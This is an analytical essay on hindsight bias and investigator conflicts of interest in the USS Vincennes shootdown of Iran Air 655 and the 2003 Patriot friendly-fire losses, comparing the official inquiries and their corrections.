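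| Group | Would have hired the operator, or held the city liable for not doing so |
|---|---|
| Before the flood | 24% (6 of 25) |
| After the flood | 58% (15 of 26) |
| After the flood, with the judge's warning | 56% (14 of 25) |

Most of the people who knew about the flood therefore condemned a choice that three-quarters of the others had made. Some of the gap may have come from comparing a planning meeting with a trial, since trials invite people to assign blame. The participants were also students who did not deliberate as a group. But a study of professional judges, quoted in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, found a similar bias. Judges who knew of the harm thought it more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence.

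### How the bias arises

Fischhoff's preferred explanation is that people immediately combine an outcome with everything else they know, and then cannot separate it. This is usually a good habit. Henriksen and Kaplan, in *Hindsight bias, outcome knowledge and adaptive learning*, treat hindsight bias as part of a broader process by which people quickly update what they know. A sailor who learns that an approaching "fighter" was an airliner ought to change how he reads such tracks, but this knowledge interferes when he tries to recall or judge what he thought before.

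People also turn events into a causal story that leads to the known ending. Fischhoff compares this to solving a maze backward, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could have gone wrong. In *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (2002), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker writes that investigators of a 1995 airliner crash near Cali, Colombia, gathered remarks from more than half an hour of flying as evidence that the crew were in a hurry, and then used the hurry to explain the crew's errors. Critics who group a warship's earlier encounters together as "aggressive" risk the same circularity unless they also count the times its crew held back.

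The outcome also affects which facts seem important. Fischhoff's students rated the relevance of each fact about the Gurkha war on a seven-point scale. In one version of the experiment, students who did not know the result gave an average rating of 4.28 to the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Those who believed that the British had won gave it 5.78, and those who believed that the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. Baron and Hershey asked 41 students to rate the arguments for and against medical decisions and found a similar effect for only some of the decisions, so shifting attention explains only part of outcome bias.

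### Remedies

The simplest remedies have mostly failed. Kamin and Rachlinski reviewed earlier attempts as well as running their own.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Telling people to ignore the outcome | No significant reduction in Fischhoff's experiment |
| Warning people about the bias | No reduction in the earlier studies |
| Urging people to try harder, or rewarding unbiased answers | No reduction in the earlier studies |
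| A judge asking jurors to imagine other outcomes | 56% found liability, against 58% without it |
| Making people write down reasons for other outcomes | Some reduction in the earlier studies, but the bias remained |
| Keeping the outcome from those who judge | Should remove the bias, but is hard to arrange |

Guilbault and colleagues likewise found that the bias was no smaller in studies where researchers tried to reduce it. Conklin's *I Knew It All Along* (2022), however, calls an instruction to jurors promising. Fischhoff's later review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warnings have no discernible effect but that helping people reconstruct past perspectives "might help". A promise to avoid hindsight in an inquiry report therefore offers little protection against it. Investigators would do better to write down, for each important cue, why a competent person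 might have read it differently.

### Reconstructing the climbing altitude

Dekker offers a fuller way to do this, drawing heavily on the work of the engineer David Woods. His method is based on the principle of local rationality, that people do what makes sense to them at the time. Woods and his colleagues distinguish data that were physically available from data that a person could have observed while doing everything else the job required. After the Cali crash, for example, the aircraft's manufacturer listed the instruments that would have revealed a wrong turn. The list shows that the data were available, but not that the pilots had any reason to look at them.

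Dekker's method has five steps. Here they are applied to one cue from the Vincennes, the airliner's rising altitude:

1. **Describe events in the crew's own terms, without psychological labels.** At 10:22 the ship broadcast warnings giving the aircraft's altitude as 9,000 and then 10,000 feet. Shortly before the launch, the tactical information coordinator reported a descent, and the air-warfare officer passed the report to the captain.
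2. **Divide them into episodes.** The obvious break is the first report of a descent, although witnesses disagreed about when it came.
3. **Establish what the equipment showed.** The text displays gave the correct altitude, and the large screens gave none.
4. **Work out each person's goals, knowledge and focus of attention.** The crew were fighting gunboats and believed that a fighter was approaching.
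5. **Only then use psychological concepts, and tie each one to specific evidence.**

A single altitude reading does not show whether an aircraft is climbing. The airliner was gaining about 30 feet per second, so two readings ten seconds apart would have shown a rise of about 300 feet. The coordinator reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, and at that rate the airliner, given its speed, would have lost about 1,000 feet in the same ten seconds. Anyone who compared two readings could have told the climb from such a descent, but doing so required remembering the first reading.

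| Person | Main task | Could he observe the climb? | What still needs explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator broadcasting the warnings | Reading out the aircraft's details | Yes, and he gave rising altitudes | Why the last warning left out the altitude |
| Tactical information coordinator | Passing track data to the officers | Yes, on his text display | Why he reported a descent |
| Air-warfare officer | Relaying reports on the boats and the aircraft | Yes, if he broke off to check | Why he trusted the report without checking |
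| Captain | Directing the gun battle | Hardly, from the large screen he was watching | Why he fired without asking for confirmation |

It is therefore misleading to say that "the crew" ignored the climb. The captain was watching a screen that could not show it, and the coordinator got wrong a figure that it was his job to read. The method helps explain the captain's mistake but not the coordinator's.

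Dekker warns against filling such a gap with a large concept that nobody can check, and "scenario fulfillment" has this weakness. It explains why the coordinator's error made the aircraft look more threatening, but not why a colleague in the same room had just read the altitude correctly. Woods has more confidence in a reconstruction that accounts for all the known data. By that standard, the possibility that the coordinator mistook range for altitude is a somewhat better explanation, because the two figures became easy to confuse only after the correct broadcasts.

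The fourth step is the hardest because much of the evidence about attention comes from memory. An investigator who relied on memories like that of the 7,800-foot reading would reconstruct a view that the witnesses had formed in hindsight. The broadcasts are much better evidence than such memories.

### The Stark and the Vincennes

The Navy's treatment of two captains can look like outcome bias, but their situations differed in more than the outcome. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Navy relieved the captain, Glenn Brindel, and reprimanded him for failing to defend his ship. Fourteen months later Captain Rogers did fire, and he faced years of questions about why he had not waited. The Stark's crew were tracking a real military aircraft, though from a country the United States did not regard as an enemy. The ship was not in a battle,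 and Brindel could have readied its defenses without shooting at the jet. Rogers was already fighting, had warnings of an Iranian attack, and was following rules that the Navy had revised because of the Stark. A reviewer could fault Brindel for not preparing and Rogers for not checking without holding either to an impossible standard. The comparison would be evidence of outcome bias only if the same reviewers would have praised Brindel's inaction had the jet flown past.

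### Biased judgments can still be right

Hindsight bias makes a judgment less reliable, but it does not make the opposite judgment true. Suppose a reviewer thinks that a competent officer would have noticed a cue, and that knowing the outcome has doubled the odds in the reviewer's mind, as it did on average for Fischhoff's students. Halving the odds gives a rough correction:

| Reviewer's estimate that a competent officer would have noticed | Odds | Odds after halving | Corrected estimate |
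|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 43% |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 9.5 to 1 | 90% |

The factor comes from experiments on students who read short passages, so nobody should apply it mechanically to an inquiry. But it suggests that the bias matters most in close cases, and that a strong case against an officer would usually remain strong after correcting for the bias.

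Outcomes can also be legitimate evidence. As Baron and Hershey explain, a result is irrelevant only if the person judging already knows everything that the decision-maker knew. When some of that information is missing, a bad outcome is a reason to suspect a bad decision. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that courts have not considered this use of outcomes systematically. The inference is often weak, however. If one crew in 20 is careless, and careless crews shoot down friendly aircraft ten times as often as careful ones, then a shootdown raises the probability that the crew was careless from 5% to about 34%. With these invented numbers, a shootdown justifies an investigation, but the crew was still probably careful.

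Read literally, the principle of local rationality cannot distinguish a reasonable mistake from a negligent one. Dekker writes that what people do makes sense to them because "otherwise they would not do it", but this is true of every deliberate act, including a reckless one. An officer who never checks his subordinates' reports, for example, may find that sensible. The principle helps to explain an action, but judging the action requires a separate standard of what the job demanded.

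Dekker wants investigators to treat human error as a symptom of deeper trouble in the organization. But the principle that people's decisions made sense to them at the time applies to everyone, including the people who run organizations. The engineers who chose Patriot's classification criteria had limited time, knowledge and attention, just as its crews did. An investigator who excuses the crew on these grounds but blames the engineers is applying the principle selectively.

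### Usable tests

An investigator can begin with recordings made at the time. For each cue, the report should state which display or circuit carried it, how long it was there, and whether the person's duties required him to look or listen. By this test, the airliner's altitude counts heavily against the coordinator and much less against the captain. The test is harder to apply to the Patriot losses because the public record on them is limited.

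Investigators can also guard against hindsight by judging a crew against standards written before the event. A crew member who skipped a required check should have done it, however the flight ended, so the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand goes too far when it tells investigators that phrases such as "the pilot should have" are a sign of hindsight bias. But Dekker makes the fair point that investigators can almost always find a rule that somebody broke, and that people break rules on uneventful days too. So an investigator should also check how often other crews ignored the same rule. If most watch teams failed to report a faulty IFF, a ship that did the same was typical, and the Navy had a wider problem.

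Peers can provide a more direct comparison. The New Zealand regulator recommends a "substitution test" to judge whether another person with the same skill and experience could have made the same error. If so, the regulator treats the error as a problem with the system. But this standard is too easy to meet, since almost any competent person could make almost any mistake. It is better to measure how many trained crews make the error in a simulator with the recorded data and the same workload. Investigators could include some scenarios with real attacks so that holding fire is not always the right answer.

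Testing 20 crews would give only a rough estimate of how often similar crews would fire. If none fired, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. If ten fired, the rate would probably be between 27% and 73%, and it would be hard to call the original decision abnormal. A normal decision could still be a poor one, because a whole service can train its people badly. But the experiment could settle part of the dispute over the reprimand that an Army board recommended after the F/A-18 loss.

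The last test is to have reviewers judge the decision before they learn its result. Almost every naval officer knows how the Vincennes case ended, so reviewers would need a disguised version. *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) used a suitable design, in which groups of doctors reviewed one real case with three different endings. Investigators of a new shootdown could give independent officers a record that stops just before the launch. Those officers would still suspect that something had gone wrong because they had been asked to review it, so the investigators would need to mix in records of real attacks and of encounters that ended harmlessly.

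## Who investigated the shootdowns and what they had at stake

Everyone who officially judged the Vincennes's crew in 1988 belonged to the chain of command. General Crist, whose Central Command supervised Navy operations in the Persian Gulf, ordered an inquiry on the day of the shootdown. He chose Rear Admiral Fogarty, his director of policy and plans, to lead it. Fogarty's report went to Crist, then to Admiral Crowe, and then to the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Probe Not Over, Reagan Says* explained that any of the three could amend the report's conclusions, and that those conclusions would help settle who was liable.

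### The first account and its corrections

The government took a public position before anyone had analyzed the ship's tapes. On 3 July, President Reagan called the shootdown "a proper defensive action" (Reagan Library, 1988). Crowe briefed reporters that afternoon. *U.S. Downs Iran Airliner; 290 Dead* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reported his account, and *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* (Los Angeles Times) later compared it with Fogarty's findings. The table also includes Reagan's claim about international waters, from his *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives* (1988), and a claim from Vice President George Bush's speech at the United Nations.

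| Official claim in July 1988 | What later evidence showed | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft was flying at about 450 knots (Crowe) | About 380 knots | Fogarty's report, August 1988 |
| It was descending (Crowe) | It was climbing | Fogarty's report |
| It was outside its air corridor (Crowe) | It was inside | Fogarty's report |
| Electronic signals indicated an F-14 (Crowe) | The airliner sent only a civilian code | Fogarty's report |
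| The US ships were in international waters (Reagan) | The Vincennes had entered Iranian waters | ICAO's report, December 1988; Crowe's testimony, July 1992 |
| Iranian boats attacked the Vincennes when it came to the aid of a ship in distress (Bush) | A boat had fired near its helicopter, but the boats turned toward the ship only after Rogers had permission to fire | Crowe's testimony, July 1992 |

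The first four claims closely resemble what the Vincennes's crew had reported. Within seven weeks, Crowe approved a report that contradicted him on all four. American officials took much longer to correct the last two in public. The early corrections showed that people in the CIC had made mistakes, but the later ones raised the question of whether the ship should have been in the fight at all.

Bush spoke on 14 July, the second day of Fogarty's formal hearings. John Buche, a State Department official who worked on the American response, recalled that Bush had discarded the department's draft and had his political writers prepare a speech for American voters. Buche's interview appears in *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), from ADST, which collects diplomats' oral histories. The U.S. Naval Institute's case study concludes that nothing Bush said about the attack was true.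 This goes too far, because the frigate Montgomery had reported gunboats challenging merchant ships on the morning of the shootdown. But Crowe told reporters that day that those ships had not asked for help.

### The letter of censure

Fogarty recommended no disciplinary or administrative action against anyone. Crist agreed about Captain Rogers but not about the air-warfare officer, Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig. He issued Lustig a non-punitive letter of censure for failing to ensure that the information he gave Rogers was accurate.

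Lustig and Rogers could both have found the airliner's altitude on a text display, but neither did. Crist faulted Lustig for this, but wrote that criticizing Rogers for paying too little attention to the air picture would be "judgemental". One reason for the difference is that assessing aircraft was Lustig's job. But Rogers's reorganization of the CIC for the Gulf had given Lustig distracting radio duties, and Crist called that reorganization a sound tactical decision.

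Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter for two reasons. He thought Lustig's performance was not culpable, and he argued that a non-punitive letter is supposed to be private and leave an officer's career unaffected, which was hardly possible after so much publicity. The second reason is sensible, but it has the odd consequence that an officer could escape a mild rebuke because his mistake was well known. Carlucci withdrew the letter on 19 August but also told reporters about it, so the public learned Lustig's name anyway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

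Crowe also placed more of the blame on Iran. By his account, Fogarty had concluded that Iran must share responsibility, but Crowe argued that it bore the "principal responsibility" because Iranian boats had started the fight and Iran had let an airliner fly into it. Yet he acknowledged in the same review that the airliner had probably not been told about the fight.

### The medals

In May 1989 Rogers received the Legion of Merit as he left command of the Vincennes. The accompanying letter praised his "tactical skills and calm direction" against the gunboats and did not mention the airliner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rogers Steps Down as Vincennes Skipper*. The letter credited him with destroying five boats, but Crowe had told reporters on the day of the battle that the two American ships had sunk two and heavily damaged a third. The Naval History and Heritage Command's count is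 still almost the same as Crowe's.

Lustig received two commendation medals, one for his four years on the ship and one for "heroic achievement" in that morning's gun battle. The Navy told the Washington Post in 1990 that it gave the awards for the officers' contributions over their whole time on board. The Lockerbie Case's *“Exceptionally meritorious conduct” by USS Vincennes officers* (2015) reprints the newspaper's report. The Navy's explanation is plausible for Rogers's medal and Lustig's first, but it does not fit Lustig's second, which was for the battle.

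The Navy awarded the medals after Fogarty's inquiry had ended, so they cannot show that the inquiry was biased. In awarding them, the Navy treated the gun battle and the shootdown as separate events, whereas Crowe treated them as closely connected when he defended Rogers, because the gun battle was a reason to suspect the aircraft.

### Whom the conclusion suited

After the reviews, the official conclusion was that operators under stress had made mistakes, that nobody was culpable, and that Aegis had worked as designed. Several groups had reason to welcome this conclusion, but it also had drawbacks for them.

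| Who | What they had at stake | How the conclusion helped | What it cost them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers and his officers | Careers and reputations | It cleared them of culpability | A public record of their mistakes |
| Admiral Less and Central Command | Less had approved firing on both the boats and the aircraft | Fogarty found that he had acted prudently | An admission that he had no real-time data with which to check the ship's reports |
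| The Aegis program | The Navy's main defense for its carrier groups | It blamed people, not sensors | Recommendations to redesign the displays |
| Carlucci and Crowe | Carlucci's decision to send the ship, and Crowe's first account | It defended the decision | Public corrections to Crowe's account |
| The Reagan administration | Compensation claims and possible condemnation abroad | It supported payments without admitting legal fault | An admission of error |

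Carlucci had approved the ship's deployment over the objection of the Navy's top admiral, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. Crowe acknowledged that the inquiry had not focused on this policy, but he endorsed it in his review, arguing that an Aegis cruiser was the best defense against Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles. He may have been right, but he was defending Carlucci's decision in a review he was sending to Carlucci.

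The suspicion about Aegis arose as soon as officials leaked the findings. "The Navy has to protect the Aegis," a congressional aide told Time, because the carrier groups depended on it. The engineers who analyzed the tapes for Fogarty included the head of the Aegis office at Dahlgren and representatives of the Navy's Aegis program office. They were well qualified to read the data but also had a reason to want the system cleared.

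Compensation gave the government another stake in the findings. On the day of the shootdown, a State Department official said the government would not decide whether to pay the families until the question of self-defense was settled. Representative Les Aspin, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, later said that a finding of human error would make Congress more likely to approve payments. The White House wanted to pay as a humanitarian gesture, without implying blame. A finding of error without culpability was convenient because it gave Congress a reason to pay without conceding that the United States had broken the law.

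Buche described the State Department's strategy as admitting the mistake, expressing regret, offering compensation and avoiding a formal condemnation. The strategy largely worked. In March 1989 the ICAO Council deplored the shootdown but did not condemn the United States. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay Iran $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the victims' families, without accepting legal liability.

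### From motive to proof

A conclusion that suits the investigators is weaker evidence than the same conclusion from someone with nothing to gain, though it may still be true. A conclusion that hurts them is stronger evidence. In an invented example, an independent inquiry would clear a sound weapon system 95% of the time and a faulty one 20% of the time, while an inquiry with a stake in the system would clear a sound one 99% of the time and a faulty one 70% of the time.

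| | If it clears the system | If it finds a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Independent inquiry | The odds that the system was sound rise by a factor of 4.8 (95 ÷ 20) | The odds that it was faulty rise by a factor of 16 (80 ÷ 5) |
| Inquiry with a stake | They rise by a factor of 1.4 (99 ÷ 70) | They rise by a factor of 30 (30 ÷ 1) |

When an inquiry with a stake in the outcome clears a system, its finding is therefore only weak evidence that the system wasn't at fault. But the finding still makes a fault slightly less likely, so we shouldn't treat the inquiry's stake as evidence that the system was faulty.

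Readers can accept that Aegis measured the altitude correctly without trusting its engineers, because witnesses on the frigate Sides saw the airliner climbing on their own ship's equipment. Their captain, David Carlson, became one of the Navy's harshest critics and had no reason to protect the Vincennes. The criticism of the displays is credible because Fogarty and Crowe made it despite having reasons to defend Aegis.

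The inquiry's handling of the reused track number is more troubling. The main theory that the computer helped cause the false report of a descent depended on this reuse, but Fogarty did not examine that part of the Link 11 evidence. The Aegis engineers were advising him on Link 11. They may have steered him away from the number change, or nobody may have realized that it mattered. The published record does not show which.

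### Signs of distortion

One sign that reviewers had distorted the inquiry would be factual findings that changed as the report went up the chain of command, but the reviews contain few such changes. Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the errors mattered and who deserved censure, but both accepted the airliner's recorded flight path and the crew's mistakes. Buche recalled that the report was "more damning" of the Vincennes than the original official version. Fogarty contradicted factual claims that Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had made on television, so he clearly did not write simply to please his superiors.

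There is much better evidence that officials withheld information. They deleted the finding that the ship had entered Iranian waters. It is hard to see what secret the deletion protected, because US naval officers gave the ship's navigation data to ICAO, which reported that December that the ship had been in Iranian waters. Officials had a better case for deleting the rules of engagement, which an enemy could have exploited.

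Fogarty's report also omits when the gunboats turned. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Crowe told the House Armed Services Committee in 1992 that the boats had turned toward the Vincennes at 10:12 Iranian time, a minute after Rogers received permission to fire. The ship's own speed could already have been closing the distance, but the timing weakens the claim that the boats' turn justified the permission.

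Fogarty's report also omits an earlier encounter that bears directly on how Rogers commanded. On 2 June an Iranian frigate, the Alborz (spelled Alhorz in the case study), stopped a merchant ship to search it for war supplies. The Vincennes took tactical control of the Sides and ordered it to take up a position about 1,500 yards behind the Alborz. Robert Hattan, who was then handing over command of the Sides to Carlson, protested by radio that this would inflame the situation. Headquarters in Bahrain agreed, released the Sides from Rogers's control, and told the Vincennes to back off and observe.

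This incident is better evidence of aggressiveness than Carlson's general impressions, because a second captain objected at the time and a higher command supported him. In his book, Rogers described himself as cautious during the encounter, which he dated to 14 June, though he later agreed that the date was wrong. An inquiry into his judgment should have examined the incident, even though it does not establish a habit or explain why he let the airliner come closer than 20 miles.

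Fogarty also seems to have neglected a simple physical check. Rogers told him that shrapnel or spent bullets had hit the ship's bow, but the investigators did not inspect the damage themselves, even though the Vincennes was in Bahrain during the inquiry. The case study later reported that a Navy video of the hull showed only shallow dents with the paint intact, though a video is a poor substitute for an inspection.

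The outside reviews disagreed with the official account mainly about the ship's conduct, not about what had happened to the airliner. The Senate Armed Services Committee held a hearing on 8 September 1988, soon after the report's release, published as *Investigation into the downing of an Iranian airliner by the U.S.S. "Vincennes"* (1989). The House Armed Services Committee returned to the case after *Newsweek* alleged a cover-up. Its hearing, published as *The July 3, 1988 attack by the Vincennes on an Iranian aircraft* (1993), includes Crowe's testimony.

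Crowe conceded that the ship had crossed into Iranian waters, but claimed a right of innocent passage, which lets a foreign ship sail peacefully through another country's waters. That is a weak defense for a ship that was pursuing gunboats. When a congressman asked whether he found any fault with Rogers, Crowe answered that he had found no "malperformance of a criminal nature". This did not answer the question, since the Navy can hold a captain responsible for conduct that is not a crime.

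In 2018 the Naval History and Heritage Command judged that Fogarty had described the shootdown accurately. It also wrote that the ship had violated standing orders by entering Iranian waters, and that Less had not known where the ship was when he let it fire on the boats. The evidence of distortion is therefore strongest for the events leading up to the gun battle, and weakest for the airliner's flight and the crew's errors about it.

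### The case for inside investigators

The Navy had good reasons to investigate itself. Fogarty's team boarded the ships within days, and few outsiders could have decoded the Aegis tapes or understood the duties of each person in the combat information center. ICAO also had to rely on American officers for the Vincennes's position. Iran was in no better position to be impartial. Fogarty could not obtain the airliner's flight recorder or wreckage, which he thought Iran was best able to provide.

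The Navy's investigation of the attack on the frigate Stark the year before also shows that inside investigators can be severe. They recommended courts-martial for the captain and his weapons officer, though the Navy let both retire. But the dead on the Stark were American sailors, and nobody had to defend a decision to fire on civilians, so the Navy's willingness to blame officers in that case does not show that it would blame them for the Vincennes shootdown.

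Insiders' access and expertise are good reasons to give them a large part in an inquiry, but not to let the same chain of command choose the investigator, edit the conclusions and decide what the public may read. The Navy could have given the tapes to an outside panel with security clearances and still relied on its own engineers to explain them.

Carlucci tried hard to understand the crew's situation. He and Crowe reenacted the shootdown in a mock-up of the ship, with people playing the different participants. But in a 1997 interview published by ADST, he said, contrary to the report he had approved, that the airliner had not been sending a civilian signal. He may have forgotten, but his mistake made the decision he had defended look more reasonable.

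### The Patriot investigations

Several organizations with different interests examined the 2003 losses, so it is possible to compare what each emphasized.

| Organization | Its position | Where it placed most weight | Findings against its own side |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Central Command | It ran the American side of the war | The failure of the Tornado's transponder | Soldiers violated launch procedures before the F/A-18 loss |
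| British board | The RAF was investigating the loss of its own aircraft and crew | Patriot's criteria, rules, training and isolation | The RAF transponder failed, and instructions to aircrew were misleading |
| Army Research Laboratory | Hawley's team worked for the service that operated Patriot | Design, testing and training | Most of its findings |
| Defense Science Board | It advised the defense secretary, and some members worked for defense companies | IFF, poor links between systems, and automatic operation | The Pentagon had long failed to fix IFF |

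The American and British conclusions about the Tornado agree on the transponder and differ mainly in what they leave out. Central Command's news release, as summarized in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, does not mention the missile criteria or training that the British board criticized. Each country had a reason to emphasize the other's failures, but the British board also published several findings against the RAF, which makes its account more credible and more complete.

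The Defense Science Board's task force had ten members, including its two chairmen. Four worked for companies, among them the defense contractors General Dynamics and SAIC, and two worked for MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which does military research. None listed Raytheon as an employer, though Raytheon briefed the group on Patriot's performance. The government adviser, Mike Eison, came from the Army office responsible for missile-defense programs. He gave five of the seven briefings at the first meeting, including one on the investigation of the friendly-fire incidents.

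These connections could have encouraged the task force to be lenient toward Patriot, and it did call the missile defense "a substantial success". It also proposed new equipment and software, which defense companies would sell. But it criticized Patriot's design and operation, and it heard from the Army's inspector general, Air Force investigators and an analyst from the Center for Naval Analyses. The public list of briefings includes nobody from the British board. The secrecy of the full report is a bigger problem than the task force's membership, because outsiders cannot check the evidence for the 2005 summary or whether officials omitted causes that the task force identified.

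The British board, Hawley and the task force all concluded that Patriot crews had learned to trust the system. Their agreement is significant because they worked for different institutions, and neither Hawley nor the task force had an obvious reason to embarrass the Army. But they were not fully independent, because Hawley's team read the official inquiries and the task force relied heavily on Army briefings.

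### The USS Iowa

In April 1989 an explosion in a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa killed 47 sailors. The Navy concluded that one of the dead, Gunner's Mate Clayton Hartwig, had caused it deliberately in order to kill himself. It relied mainly on an FBI "equivocal death analysis", an attempt to reconstruct a dead person's state of mind. *APA's Expert Panel in the Congressional Review of the USS Iowa Incident* (Poythress, Otto and colleagues, 1993) reports that the House Armed Services Committee strongly criticized both the FBI's report and the Navy's conclusion, partly because of a review by 12 psychologists. In 1991, after further technical tests, the Navy said it could not prove Hartwig had done it and expressed regret to his family.

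Both the Iowa and Vincennes inquiries used psychology to explain what had happened in a sailor's mind, but Fogarty also had recordings of what the Vincennes's computer showed. The Navy accused a dead man of mass murder in the Iowa explosion, while Fogarty's psychological explanation excused the men he described, who were alive to dispute his account.

The Iowa case suggests that outside experts are a much better safeguard when they can challenge the evidence as well as interpret it. The psychologists who examined that case tested the method behind the Navy's conclusion, while those who testified about the Vincennes had largely accepted the official account.

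### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how people can blame a human operator for an automated system's failure even though the operator had little control over the system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the organizations behind it.

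To test the idea, we need to know both how much control the operator had and who took the blame. Blame can mean finding that someone caused an accident or deciding to punish them.

| Case | Whom investigators faulted | Consequences | Fit with Elish's idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Mainly two petty officers and Lustig | A censure, later withdrawn | Partial: the finding protected Aegis, but the operators had real control |
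| Tornado | No individual in the Patriot crew | None | Poor: Central Command blamed a transponder and the British blamed many parts of the system |
| F/A-18 | The tactical director, among others | An Army board recommended a reprimand, but Central Command said discipline was not warranted | Good, if he did not know his order would launch missiles |
| Gettysburg | Mainly the captain | Severe criticism | Partial: IFF was failing, but he could have taken precautions |

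The idea fits the Vincennes least well on the altitude reports, where the machine was right. Operators could read the correct altitude and reported a descent anyway, so it was fair to say the mistake was theirs. The idea fits better if the "system" includes the displays and the organization of the CIC, over which the petty officers had little control. It may be even more useful for describing how blame moved down the ranks. Fogarty traced the errors mainly to enlisted operators, Crist censured a lieutenant commander, and neither faulted the captain or the admiral.

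The F/A-18 shootdown is the clearest example. If Hawley is right that the launch was accidental, a reprimand for failing to stop the missile would have held the tactical director responsible for the few seconds when he had the least control. But the public record does not show that the Army ever issued the reprimand, and other investigators openly criticized the machine. Across these cases, operators often took part of the blame, but this did not reliably spare everyone else.

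### The critics' interests

Carlson thought the Navy avoided hard questions because blaming him for not speaking up would have meant blaming Rogers, and then Less for approving the attack on the boats. This theory, which he gave to the U.S. Naval Institute, is reasonable, but he had no direct evidence that investigators thought this way. He also had his own reputation to protect, because his crew had identified the airliner and he had not warned the Vincennes. An account centered on Rogers's aggression draws attention away from that failure. To his credit, Carlson raised it himself and said he bore some of the responsibility.

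Rogers had more to lose than anyone else. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Crew Gets Upbeat Welcome Home* reported that when he returned in October 1988, he said Iran bore most of the blame. His track-number theory would make his mistake easier to understand, and he was promoting a book when he discussed the shootdown on television in 1992.

Journalists gain from finding a scandal. *Newsweek* was right that the Vincennes was in Iranian waters, but Crowe disputed its claim that the United States had secretly seized several Iranian vessels besides the minelayer Iran Ajr. Time's *Sailing The Sea of Lies* reported that Pentagon photographs from the period supported him. Even if *Newsweek* was wrong about the seizures, its claim about the ship's position rests on separate evidence.

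Contractors have an interest in blaming accidents on operators, or on old equipment that they can replace. Researchers can also benefit, either by winning funding, as stress researchers did after the Vincennes, or by being proved right. A finding that automation had caused the Patriot losses would vindicate Hawley's early warning and his profession. His stake in that finding is a reason to check his work against the pre-war test results, but not a reason to dismiss it.

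Records made before anyone had a shootdown to explain would settle some of these disputes. For the encounter of 2 June 1988, the relevant records would be the radio logs of the Sides, the Vincennes and the headquarters in Bahrain.
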